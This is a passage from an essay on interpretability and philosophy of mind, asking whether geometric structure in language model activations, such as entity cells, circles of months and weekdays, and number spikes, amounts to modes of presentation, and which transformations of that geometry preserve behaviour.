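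They also replaced names with "X" in questions the model could normally answer, and activated the named entity's cell at that position. A correct answer then appeared among the model's top five predictions 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they activated another entity's cell. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to his usual cell. "FBI" and its full form shared a cell, as did "Paris" in several scripts. In four models from other families, different forms of a name led to exactly the same cell only 30–50% of the time.

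Yona and colleagues conclude that the cells encode an entity's identity rather than a string of letters, but some of the cells they list may respond to a word more than to an entity. Madrid has the same cell as the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy has the same cell as Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, which is where the activations were measured. "Jesus" and "Jesus in Islam" arguably have one referent, but they end in different words and have different cells. A response to the final word can't explain the results for "FBI" or for "Paris" in different scripts, but a cell shared by a city and a football club doesn't fix reference by itself.

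Anthropic's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is further evidence of convergence across languages. Paperno notes that it responds to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it.

Descriptions seem to converge with names in later layers than names do with each other. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) gave three small models descriptions of 200 everyday objects that left out the objects' names, each followed by "This object is called". It then compared the activation at "called" with activations for the object's name and for ten similar names. The right name usually ranked at or near the top in the middle layers, about 40–75% of the way through the network. A later match makes sense because identifying an object from a description takes more processing than recognizing its name.

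The causal evidence is more mixed. Cárdenas Piepereit moved this single activation into a prompt without a description. When this was done halfway through the network, the probability of the right name rose by only 6–16% compared with activations from other descriptions. Three-quarters of the way through, it rose about a hundredfold or more. By then the model is close to outputting the name, so the activation may represent the coming word more than the object.

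Some of the models' failures resemble the reversal curse. The smallest model could pick the right description for 65 objects that it failed to name from their descriptions. The activation after the description was not significantly less similar to the name's activation for such objects than for comparable objects that the models named. This is weak evidence, because there were only 15 to 34 matched pairs per model, but it suggests that a model can connect a description with a name and still fail to produce the name.

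If "Superman" and "Clark Kent" converged on exactly the same activations from some layer onwards, the choice of name could make no difference to anything that depended only on those activations. Fine-grained content would exist only in earlier layers, before the model had identified who the text was about. This would fit Millikan's view that having two ways of thinking of one thing is usually a stage before recognition.

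Convergence can't be complete in a model that understands reports of belief. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) uses the example of "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" and the same sentence with "Clark Kent" in place of "Superman". To tell the two sentences apart, a model has to keep some trace of which name it read. That trace might be only the name's spelling, which on Fodor's theory is a property of the vehicle.

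If convergence is partial, an activation might be the sum of a component for the referent, *e*(*r*), and a remainder that depends on the expression, *d*(*m*). The remainder would be the candidate for a mode of presentation. Entity cells suggest a way to test this on pairs such as David Guetta and Jack Back. Researchers could activate Guetta's cell at the words "Jack Back". If the model's answer about his occupation changed from "actor" to "DJ", the model had probably failed to connect the name with the man. If the cell was already active and the answer was still wrong, they could replace the remainder for "Jack Back" with the one for "David Guetta". If that corrected the answer, the model would have had two presentations of the same man that affected its answers differently. Guetta's position relative to other people and places would be the same under both names, so the difference would lie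 in the remainder.

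## Geometry inherited from the statistics of text

The shapes described so far may reflect the statistics of the training data. People mention December more often alongside January than alongside July, so a model that learns to predict text could place December near January even if it never needs to use the order of the months. On this deflationary reading, structured geometry is not evidence of a mode of presentation.

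The statistical reading is strongest when it predicts a shape in detail rather than just suggesting a possible cause. From a table of how often pairs of words occur together, we can calculate that the months will lie on a circle, and even how that circle will bend. The circle should then also appear in systems that do no reasoning. Nobody thinks a table of word counts has a way of thinking about December, so if the table already contains the circle, finding it in a language model is little evidence that the model has one.

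### From word counts to a circle

Karkada and colleagues carry out this calculation for word embeddings. These are vectors that older methods such as word2vec assign to the words in a vocabulary, one vector per word whatever the context. Let *P*ᵢ be the frequency of word *i*, and *P*ᵢⱼ the frequency with which words *i* and *j* occur within a few words of each other. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, *P*ᵢⱼ would equal *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ. The departure from this is

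*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ).

If December and January occur together twice as often as chance would predict, their entry in the table *M* is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Earlier work had shown that word2vec in effect finds the main eigenvectors of this table. An eigenvector is a list of values, one per word, and multiplying it by the table scales every value by the same number, the eigenvalue. A word's coordinates in the embedding are its values in the main eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of that eigenvector's eigenvalue.

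The circle then follows in five steps:

1. Suppose that the entry for two months depends only on the number of months *s* between them, so that it equals some function *C*(*s*). December and January count as one month apart.
2. Each row of the 12 × 12 table for months is then the row above it moved along by one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Mathematicians call such a table circulant.
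3. Take a wave that completes *n* cycles a year, which gives month *j* the value cos(2π*nj*/12). Multiplying by the table replaces this value with the sum, over all separations *s*, of *C*(*s*) cos(2π*n*(*j* + *s*)/12).
4. *C* is the same forwards and backwards, so the sine terms for *s* and −*s* cancel. What remains is the original wave multiplied by *λ*ₙ, the sum of *C*(*s*) cos(2π*ns*/12). The wave is therefore an eigenvector, and so is the matching sine wave, with the same eigenvalue.
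5. The cosine and sine for *n* = 1 together give month *j* the coordinates √(*λ*₁/6) × (cos(2π*j*/12), sin(2π*j*/12)). These are twelve evenly spaced points on a circle.

Waves with more cycles per year add smaller circles in other dimensions. Their sizes depend on how quickly *C* falls as months get further apart. In Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that it falls roughly exponentially, at a rate set by a number called the kernel width. As an example, take a width of three months, so that *C* shrinks by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, every three months. Counting the same months in earlier and later years as well, the eigenvalues are

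*λ*ₙ = (1 − *q*²) / (1 − 2*q* cos(30° × *n*) + *q*²), where *q* = *e*^(−1/3) ≈ 0.717.

| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Radius of circle | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.79 | 0.55 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 10% |

A plot of the top two principal components would show only the largest circle. A third component adds a wave that rises and falls twice a year, which bends the circle into a saddle. Karkada and colleagues found this saddle in real representations of the months. The theory predicted the relative sizes of the waves well, but not their absolute scale, both in embeddings trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B.

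The embeddings of historical years lie along a smooth curve, except for small kinks at the years of the two world wars, which Wikipedia discusses far more than neighbouring years. One would expect these kinks if the curve is inherited from text, but there is no obvious reason to expect them from a system that simply represents years as points in time.

The word "May" suggests a limit to the theory. In word embeddings it lies off the circle of months, because "may" also expresses permission or possibility. In Gemma, it moves towards its place on the circle over successive layers when the prompt makes clear that the word names a month. A table with one entry per pair of words can't account for this shift, so the language model must further process the geometry it inherits.

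### Why the circle survives without its source

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes only from months occurring near other months. They set the table's entry for every pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance, and then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, leaving "May" aside, and the similarities between their vectors closely matched the removed statistics.

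The circle survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Each month therefore has a distinctive pattern of association with thousands of words, and neighbouring months have similar patterns. Deleting 144 entries hardly changes these patterns. In a mathematical model of the effect, the eigenvalues for the seasons grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deleted block stays the same size. Adding ten seasonal words to a table that otherwise contained only the months was enough to restore the circle. Adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead left the months in the wrong order.

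This result makes the statistical explanation more robust, but it also gives less reason to dismiss the geometry as "merely the statistics of text." The circle can arise because skiing and hurricanes are seasonal, which affects what people write about them, even if nobody recites the names of the months. A month's position on the circle therefore carries some information about the time of year, not just about a list of names.

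Autoencoders, a different kind of network, also inherit geometry from the statistics of text. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders to compress and then rebuild lists showing which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia. The months formed a circle in the vectors that an autoencoder learned, and they also formed one when the researchers applied principal component analysis directly to the raw lists, with no network involved.

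In their explanation, overlap between the features for two words can help a network when the words tend to occur together. This revises the usual account of superposition, in which overlap is noise that the network has to suppress. For example, "Christmas" is more likely to be in a passage that contains "December", so a vector for "December" that points partly in the direction of "Christmas" makes the rebuilt list more accurate. If all twelve months are in the passage, their contributions to "Christmas" cancel out.

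Prieto and colleagues also found that the shape depends on how many dimensions the network has available, as well as on the statistics. They gave an autoencoder 12 artificial features with circular correlations and varied the number of dimensions it could use to store them. With fewer than six dimensions, it arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it put them in opposite pairs, and with twelve, it gave each feature its own direction at right angles to the rest. The correlations were the same throughout, so a network with enough dimensions could learn from text with circular correlations without forming a circle.

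### Chords, stars and years

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the argument from months to any family of items whose statistics have a symmetry. A symmetry here is a way of rearranging the items that leaves the whole co-occurrence table unchanged, such as moving every month forward by one. They prove that the symmetry determines a set of basic functions, like the sines and cosines for months, and that the embeddings consist of these functions, with the data determining only how large each one is.

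One test of the theory used the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. The chord statistics stay nearly the same if we transpose every chord by the same interval, or if we reverse the direction of every interval, which exchanges major and minor. The theory predicts from this symmetry that the chord vectors form two interleaved circles, one of major and one of minor chords. In the main plane, these were the circle of fifths, an arrangement familiar from music theory. The predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

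The other new test examined whether word statistics could account for language models' apparent map of the night sky. Earlier researchers had found that models asked about stars and constellations arrange them on a sphere, roughly as they appear from Earth. Storan and colleagues looked for the same arrangement in the word statistics of four old stargazing guides, which together contain only 131,000 tokens. The resulting embeddings matched the true positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 when the objects were shuffled. For the activations of Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, the corresponding figures were 0.92 and 0.12.

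The match with the guides is less impressive than it sounds, because Storan and colleagues chose these four from 24 books whose statistics they had checked, picking ones that already tracked positions in the sky. A much larger sample of Wikipedia showed no such pattern. The theorems also concern word embeddings, and the researchers acknowledge that extending them to a language model's activations is an assumption. But their simulations suggest that roughly 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would produce a sphere as sharp as the model's, and a large model could easily have been trained on that much, so the sphere is weaker evidence of a map than it first appears.

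If statistics can produce shapes that match their subject matter, we also need to know which distances in those shapes to compare with distances between items. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, argue for distance along the curve. Suppose that activations have length 1, and that for two items a small distance *d* apart, the cosine similarity of their activations is about 1 − *cd*² for some constant *c*. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, which here is about 2*cd*², so the activations are about √(2*c*) × *d* apart. Each small step between items therefore corresponds to a proportional step along the curve, and adding up the steps shows that the same holds for long paths. A straight line between distant points cuts across the curve, so its length needn't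 be proportional to the distance between the items.

For dates of the year in one of OpenAI's text embedding models, distance along the curve correlated at 0.97 with distance round the calendar. The years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 were in the right order but unevenly spaced. They had a correlation of 0.99 with a scale based on the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

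This spacing looks more like a mode of presentation than the other shapes in this section, because it seems to present each year by how long ago it was. Unlike the order of the years, it depends on when someone is thinking about them. The deflationary reading can still explain the spacing, since people writing in the 2010s probably drew finer distinctions between recent years than between distant ones. The result also calls for caution because Modell and colleagues chose the logarithmic scale after an even one had failed, and they didn't test whether GPT-2 uses the spacing.

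### Waves that any smooth sequence produces

Some of the structure in published plots may come from the method of analysis, because principal component analysis turns almost any smooth sequence into waves, whatever the sequence represents. Karkada and colleagues prove that the principal components are sinusoidal for a sequence with two ends, such as the years, in which similarity falls off exponentially with distance. One component rises from one end of the sequence to the other. The next is high in the middle and low at both ends, or the reverse. Plotting these two against each other bends the sequence into a horseshoe, and further components add ripples.

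Statisticians have long warned about horseshoes because data with very little structure can produce them. One example is a point that moves through a space of thousands of dimensions, taking each step in a new random direction. The only order in its path is that each position is one step from the last, yet the first two principal components of the path trace a smooth arch and account for about three-quarters of the variance. The positions in the middle share no property that those at both ends lack, although somebody looking at the plot might think they do.

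This is a reason to doubt some readings of curves and ripples, but not all. The month circle isn't a horseshoe, because December and January are close in the full space as well as in the plot. The number circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 aren't artefacts of this kind either, since artefactual waves get steadily weaker as their frequency rises and don't peak at particular periods. The helix's circle of period 100 is more suspect, because Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to the numbers from 0 to 99, and any smooth sequence would produce slow waves over the whole range.

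Ripples can be useful even if their origin is unremarkable. Karkada and colleagues show that each additional wave lets a linear probe locate an item on its line more precisely, and later layers could in principle use the waves in the same way.

### A larger spike and no last digit

The number circles may have their own simple statistical source. *Convergent Evolution* reports spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model tested, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and in classical word embeddings. The spikes appeared even without a model, in the frequencies of numbers in the training text. This happens because people write round numbers more often than others, so a number's frequency varies with its last digit.

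The researchers then asked whether a spike shows that a network has organised numbers by their last digit. They trained a transformer, a Gated DeltaNet and an LSTM, each with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens. The Gated DeltaNet is a newer design that carries information forward in a compact memory, and the LSTM is an older design that also reads text one token at a time. They trained linear probes on each network's embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999. The scores below are Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance performance and 100 is perfect.

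| Source of the number vectors | Spike at period 10 | Odd or even | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Yes | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | Yes, larger than the transformer's | Chance | Chance |
| Frequency in the text | Yes | Chance | Chance |

A theorem in the same paper explains how the LSTM can have the larger spike and still fail. The spikes for a period of 10 measure how far apart the average vectors for the ten last digits are. If there is no spike, the ten averages coincide, and no linear probe can do better than guessing. But a probe has to classify individual numbers, whose vectors may be scattered widely around these averages. So for a spike of any size, the vectors can be arranged so that the best linear probe is barely better than guessing.

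A simple arrangement of this kind places each number on a line, at the sum of its last digit and the number of tens in it. The number 42 goes at 4 + 2 = 6, along with 6, 15, 24, 33, 51 and 60. The average position rises by one step with each successive last digit, which produces a spike at period 10. However, the 1,000 numbers share only 109 positions, and numbers at the same position all have different last digits. A rule that predicts one last digit for each position can therefore get at most 109 numbers right, while guessing would get 100. In the LSTM, the scatter similarly obscures the differences between the averages.

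Changes to the training text separated the two properties further. When the researchers replaced every number with one drawn at random according to its overall frequency, the transformer kept its spikes, but its score for the last digit fell to chance. The score fell from 85 to 29 when they moved numbers into unrelated passages while keeping the order of the numbers, and to 45 when they allowed only one number in each training sequence. The readable structure therefore depends on which words and numbers occur together, not only on how common each number is. These co-occurrences are also statistics of the text, and both the transformer and the LSTM learned from the same text, so the difference between the two networks is not one between genuine and statistical structure.

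The researchers also trained transformers only on sums, without any other text. When the numbers had up to nine digits and the models had to process them in blocks of three, probes could read the last digit almost perfectly. When the sums were in base 15, the periods that probes could read became 3, 5 and 15. With small sums in which every number was a single token, the structure varied between training runs and the probes stayed near chance. The demands of the task shaped the geometry in these experiments, so the deflationary reading can't fully explain the geometry of numbers.

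### Origin and use

The month circle could have content even if the deflationary reading is right about its origin. Children learn the order of the months from hearing other people recite it, and adults learn much of what they know about distant places from text, but we don't conclude that their thoughts about months and places are empty. Most naturalistic theories also require a representation to carry information, which is itself a statistical relation, so we should expect a state that has content to have an origin in statistics.

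The deflationary reading is stronger as a claim about evidence. Suppose we start with even odds that a network uses its circle of months in reasoning. If the statistics of text would produce a circle in 95% of networks that use it and 90% of those that don't, finding a circle raises the probability only from 50% to 51%. Llama has a circle for months but doesn't use it as expected, since it adds months as decimal numbers. A model may also use the points of a shape without using what lies between them, as the empty arcs between weekdays suggest.

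Differences in position that come from the statistics of text will sometimes match differences in mode of presentation and sometimes not. The statistics could produce something like Frege's puzzle, which is promising for anyone who hopes to find modes of presentation in geometry. "Hesperus" occurs with words about the evening and "Phosphorus" with words about the morning, so a method based on co-occurrence would give them different vectors although both refer to Venus. But "colour" and "color" also occur with different words, because British and American writers discuss different things, and nobody would say that the two spellings present colour in different ways. We can't tell these cases apart from position alone, so we have to look at what the network does with the difference.

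### Three grades of evidence

These results suggest sorting evidence about a geometry into three grades.

| Grade | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | A shape appears in a plot or a frequency spectrum | The LSTM's spikes for numbers |
| Decodable | A simple probe recovers the relevant property for new items | Last digits in the transformer's embeddings |
| Used | Changing the geometry changes the output as predicted | Weekday coordinates in Mistral and Llama |

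Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, draw a similar distinction across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. They separate conceptions of representation that require only information, those that also require a usable format, and those that require the system to use the information. Signals from the retina, for example, carry information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process them further before a simple read-out could identify it. Baker and colleagues don't rank the conceptions, because different ones suit different research projects. But modes of presentation have to pass the effect test, so for them the conception that requires use takes priority.

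The grades aren't strictly ordered. A property can be decodable but not visible in a plot if the activations vary too little along the directions that encode it. It can also be decodable without being used, as with the circular code for the day of the year that Fadnavis and colleagues' probe found in Gemma 2 2B.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, used a probe to fit a curve to Llama 2 7B's activations for songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The probe searches for all linearly readable functions of the release date, not just the date itself, and the resulting curve separated the decades. Modell then changed the model's activations by adding vectors that traced this curve. This could influence which release year the model gave, so the model uses information that lies along the curve.

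Even this doesn't show that the model uses the arrangement of the years, since a lookup table could produce the same result. To show that the arrangement matters, researchers would have to change the distances or the order while keeping every year distinguishable, and find that some inference about time goes wrong. In GPT-2, where the spacing is logarithmic, they could move the activations for 1900 and 1901 as far apart as those for 1998 and 1999, and check whether the model becomes better at telling the two earlier years apart. If nothing changed, the spacing would reflect how people write about the past but wouldn't be a mode of presentation for the model.

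## Which changes to the geometry preserve a mode of presentation

Researchers have to change an arrangement of activations to test whether it matters, and some changes should matter more than others. Suppose we rotate every activation in a network and adjust the later layers to match. Monday's activation has new coordinates, but we would not say that the network has a new mode of presentation for Monday. If we instead swap the activations for Monday and Thursday without adjusting the later layers, the network will give wrong answers. It is harder to decide whether a mode of presentation survives intermediate changes, such as stretching the circle of weekdays or reordering the days on it.

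### A ladder of transformations

The table lists changes from strictest to loosest. Each row includes the changes in the rows above it, and the last row also allows the later layers to change.

| Change | What it preserves | Measure that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection | All distances and angles | Procrustes distance |
| Uniform scaling | Angles and ratios of distances | Representational similarity analysis (RSA), centred kernel alignment (CKA) |
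| Invertible linear maps | Straight lines, and whatever a linear read-out can recover | Linear regression (in part), model stitching with a linear layer |
| Continuous deformation | Closed loops and the order of points along them | None of these |
| Any change that leaves input-output behaviour intact | Only the behaviour | A comparison of outputs alone |

Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one set of activations until it lies as close as possible to another, then adds up the gaps that remain. Two circles of different sizes still have gaps, so the measure ignores rotation but not scaling. RSA and CKA ignore both, as *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) explains. RSA compares the similarities between items in one network with those in another, much as Laakso and Cottrell compared distances. For CKA, let *X* and *Y* hold the two networks' activations,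 with a row for each item and an average of zero in each column. The linear version is

‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 for identical arrangements, and 0 when none of one network's coordinates correlates with any of the other's.

Linear regression can be used to score the similarity of two networks by predicting one network's activations from weighted sums of the other's. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) points out that invertible linear maps are guaranteed to leave this score unchanged only when applied to the activations used as predictors. Stretching a direction in the predicted activations gives that direction more weight in the score.

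Model stitching runs the first half of one network, passes the activations through a small trained layer into the second half of another, and checks whether the combination still performs the task. Of these measures, only stitching involves a read-out. *Representational Convergence is not One Thing*, an essay that surveys this research, reports that linear maps can often join independently trained networks with surprisingly little loss.

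The same essay treats agreement about which items are nearest neighbours as topological, which would put it on the rung for continuous deformation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) instead puts it on the same rung as RSA and CKA. This seems right, because stretching the space along a single direction can change which item is nearest.

The last rung permits very large changes to the geometry. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied two-layer linear networks, which they could analyse exactly. For a network that learned where items belong in a hierarchy, they found weights that made the items' hidden activations trace the outline of an elephant without changing the outputs. In a more realistic network, they rearranged the activations for 1,024 images of handwritten digits into a picture of two elephants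 without changing how the network classified any of its training images.

### Compensating weights

A simple argument shows that distances can change without any change in behaviour. Suppose that a layer multiplies an activation *h* by a matrix of weights *W*. Choose any invertible matrix *A*, then replace *h* with *Ah* and *W* with *WA*⁻¹. The result is

(*WA*⁻¹)(*Ah*) = *Wh*,

so everything after this point happens exactly as before.

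For example, suppose that a network's code for the weekdays combines three circles. With *θ* = 2π*i*/7 for day *i*, the code is

(cos *θ*, sin *θ*, 0.1 cos 2*θ*, 0.1 sin 2*θ*, 0.1 cos 3*θ*, 0.1 sin 3*θ*).

The large circle accounts for 98% of the variance, so a plot would show a ring with the days in order. If *A* multiplies the last four coordinates by ten, the squared distance between days *k* apart becomes the sum of 2 − 2 cos(2π*nk*/7) for *n* = 1, 2 and 3. The three cosines add up to −½ for any two different days, so the squared distance between them is always 7.

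| Days apart | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 2.65 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 2.65 |

Sunday is no longer closer to Monday than Thursday is, but if *WA*⁻¹ replaces *W*, the network answers every question as it did before. The same method works for any seven points that are affinely independent, meaning that none lies in the flat space through the other six. It doesn't work for seven points exactly in a plane, because an invertible linear map can only turn a circle into an ellipse. But real activations have thousands of dimensions, and small irregularities make it almost certain that seven of them will be affinely independent.

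Distances alone therefore can't determine the role of Monday's activation. The distance between a network's vectors for "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" also can't measure how differently the network presents Venus under the two names, because a compensated stretch could move those vectors apart or closer together without changing any of the network's answers about Hesperus or Phosphorus.

One response is to compare networks only by measures that are unchanged by any invertible linear map. Kornblith and colleagues prove that when there are at least as many dimensions as items, such a measure gives the same score to every set of linearly independent activations. With seven days and thousands of dimensions, it couldn't distinguish a slightly irregular circle from an orthogonal code. Using thousands of sentences about weekdays instead of seven averages would avoid this problem, but much of the comparison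 would then be about the sentences rather than the days.

Kornblith and colleagues also observe that training is sensitive to these maps. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, and networks with different starting weights end up with similar large principal components. This is a good reason to consider distances when explaining how a network learns, but a weaker reason to think that distances affect what a trained network does.

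Braun and colleagues give distances a better defence, which depends on noise. An error in the read-out weights does more damage when the activations are large, and an error in the earlier weights does more damage when the read-out weights are large. In their linear networks, the expected harm from small random errors in the weights grows with

‖activations‖² + ‖read-out weights‖².

For a given task, only one geometry minimises this sum, up to rotation and reflection. By the formula, a network that had to give each day of the week a separate label would make the days equidistant, while one that had to output positions on a seven-day dial would arrange them in a circle. Selecting for robustness to noisy inputs or for accuracy on new data does not narrow the options to one geometry. So in networks under pressure to tolerate errors in their weights, distances between representations can be evidence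 of what the task requires, even though other distances would support the same behaviour.

### What normalisation rules out

In transformers, adjusting the next weights usually can't compensate exactly for a stretch of the residual stream, because a normalisation step comes first. The most common kind, RMSNorm, divides each activation by the root mean square of its coordinates, which gives all activations the same length. Rotation doesn't change length, so rotating an activation before this step gives the same result as rotating it afterwards. *SliceGPT* (2024) uses this fact to prove that we can rotate all the activations that pass between a transformer's blocks without changing the output, as long as we adjust the weights to match.

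Stretching a coordinate before normalisation, by contrast, changes the result even if the stretch is undone afterwards. In a simplified normalisation that only divides by length, (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8) and (4, 3) becomes (0.8, 0.6). If we multiply the second coordinate by ten before normalising and divide it by ten afterwards, the two results have lengths of 0.125 and 0.165 instead of 1. The shortfall depends on the activation, so no fixed matrix can correct it.

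RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, but we can first absorb these numbers into the neighbouring weights, as *QuaRot* (2024) notes. LayerNorm, an older kind of normalisation, treats one direction specially because it subtracts the average of the coordinates, but SliceGPT rewrites LayerNorm networks in an equivalent RMSNorm form. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows that RMSNorm's output also doesn't depend on the overall size of its input. The general symmetries of the residual stream are therefore roughly rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, none of which changes relative distances.

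This makes distances in the residual stream less arbitrary than the compensating-weights argument suggests. But knowing the symmetries only shows which differences can't matter. Other differences may not matter either, since two activations could be far apart along a direction that no later layer reads.

Stretching is again allowed inside attention. An attention head computes how much one token draws on another from the dot product of the first token's query vector *q* and the second token's key vector *k*. Replacing *q* with *Λq* and *k* with *Λ*⁻ᵀ*k*, where *Λ*⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of *Λ*, leaves their dot product unchanged. Many models rotate queries and keys to encode word order, which restricts the choice of *Λ*, but Yao and colleagues show that enough freedom remains to change the angles between keys.

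Their example is KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the cosine similarity between them. Two sets of weights that compute the same function can lead it to discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues suggest using this distance instead:

*d*(*k*₁, *k*₂)² = (*k*₁ − *k*₂)ᵀ *Ω* (*k*₁ − *k*₂),

where *Ω* is the average of *qq*ᵀ over the queries that actually occur. It equals the average squared change in the attention score when one key takes the place of the other, and it stays the same whatever *Λ* we choose. It can do so because it measures the keys by what the queries do with them.

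### Choosing an inner product

A similar problem arises at a language model's output. The model has a vector *λ*(*x*) for the context *x* and a vector *γ*(*y*) for each possible next word *y*, and the probability of *y* is proportional to exp(*λ*(*x*)ᵀ*γ*(*y*)). There is no normalisation between these two vectors, so for any invertible matrix *A*, replacing *γ*(*y*) with *Aγ*(*y*) and *λ*(*x*) with *A*⁻ᵀ*λ*(*x*) leaves every probability unchanged. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, conclude that training doesn't determine an inner product, the operation that defines lengths and angles. We have to choose one on other grounds.

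They propose that concepts that can vary independently should lie at right angles. A word can be English or French and male or female in any combination, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show, so the direction from English to French should be at right angles to the direction from male to female. Park and colleagues also assume that such concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, which leads them to the causal inner product

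⟨*u*, *v*⟩ = *u*ᵀ Cov(*γ*)⁻¹ *v*.

Cov(*γ*) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which records how their coordinates vary together. Their principle doesn't fully determine this formula, since in *d* dimensions it leaves *d* numbers free, which they set to 1 for convenience. But the formula has the invariance we want. If *A* transforms the word vectors, their covariance becomes *A* Cov(*γ*) *A*ᵀ, and

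(*Au*)ᵀ (*A* Cov(*γ*) *A*ᵀ)⁻¹ (*Av*) = *u*ᵀ Cov(*γ*)⁻¹ *v*,

so a compensated stretch no longer changes any length or angle.

In Llama 2 7B, most pairs of the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues tested were nearly at right angles by this measure. Shifting the context vector from male to female made "queen" more likely relative to "king", but didn't make "King" more likely relative to "king". The shift result adds little to the angle result because it follows from the angles. The change in the log-odds of two words is the dot product of the shift and the difference between their vectors.

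The angles themselves may not be informative either. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) applied the same inner product to Gemma 2B, which Park's group used in later work, and found that it makes almost everything nearly orthogonal. Words for joy were roughly at right angles to sadness, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. Made-up categories that grouped "toaster" with "penguin" were also nearly orthogonal, as were word vectors from an untrained model. Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway, and dividing by the covariance (whitening) pushes vectors further apart.

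In the weekday example, whitening the seven days by their own covariance would erase the circle, because it is the same stretch that made them equidistant. Whitening by the covariance of a whole vocabulary is less drastic, because there are far more words than dimensions. Still, the causal inner product gains its invariance by discarding information about which directions vary most, and a circle in a plot consists of that information.

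### The week in a different order

The compensated stretch changes distances but preserves behaviour. We can also change which days are neighbours while preserving the structure that makes a circle useful for arithmetic. If we number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday and place day *i* at 2*i*/7 of a turn, the order around the circle becomes Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday.

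Monday's neighbours are now Friday and Thursday, but adding days is still rotation, by 2/7 of a turn per day. For example, Wednesday is at 4/7, and adding five days rotates it by 10/7 to 14/7, or two full turns, which is Monday's position. Adding a day always rotates by the same amount in only six of the 720 ways to order seven days around a circle. In alphabetical order, for example, going from Monday to Tuesday takes four steps, but going from Tuesday to Wednesday takes one.

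The usual measures don't detect what the two circles have in common. The table compares three other codes with the ordinary circular code.

| Code | Correlation of distances | CKA | Variance of the circular code that linear regression predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle of twice the size | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Orthogonal code | Undefined | 0.58 | 100% |
| Re-ordered circle | −0.5 | 0 | 0% |

The re-ordered circle has no similarity to the original under CKA or linear regression. Stitching with a linear layer would fail too, since no linear map takes each day on one circle to the same day on the other. If all that matters about the circle is that adding days is rotation, the two circles should count as the same, and these measures give the opposite result.

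But order matters for other purposes. A small disturbance to Monday could now turn it into Friday but not Sunday. A simple read-out could pick out the weekend with one threshold on the ordinary circle, but not here, because Wednesday lies between Saturday and Sunday.

Trained networks do form re-ordered circles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. On one network's three circles, the number 1 was at 17/59, 3/59 and 44/59 of a turn from 0, so the neighbours of 0 were 7 and 52, 20 and 39, and 4 and 55, respectively. Nothing in this task makes consecutive numbers similar, so training did not push the network to place them next to each other. Consecutive weekdays are similar in ordinary text, which may be why language models keep them in calendar order.

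### Two algorithms on one kind of circle

Zhong and colleagues examined two of these transformers in detail. Both learned the task and arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles. One had ordinary attention and used the Clock algorithm, which adds the angles of the two numbers. The other had attention that the researchers fixed so that it didn't depend on the numbers, and it used what they named the Pizza algorithm.

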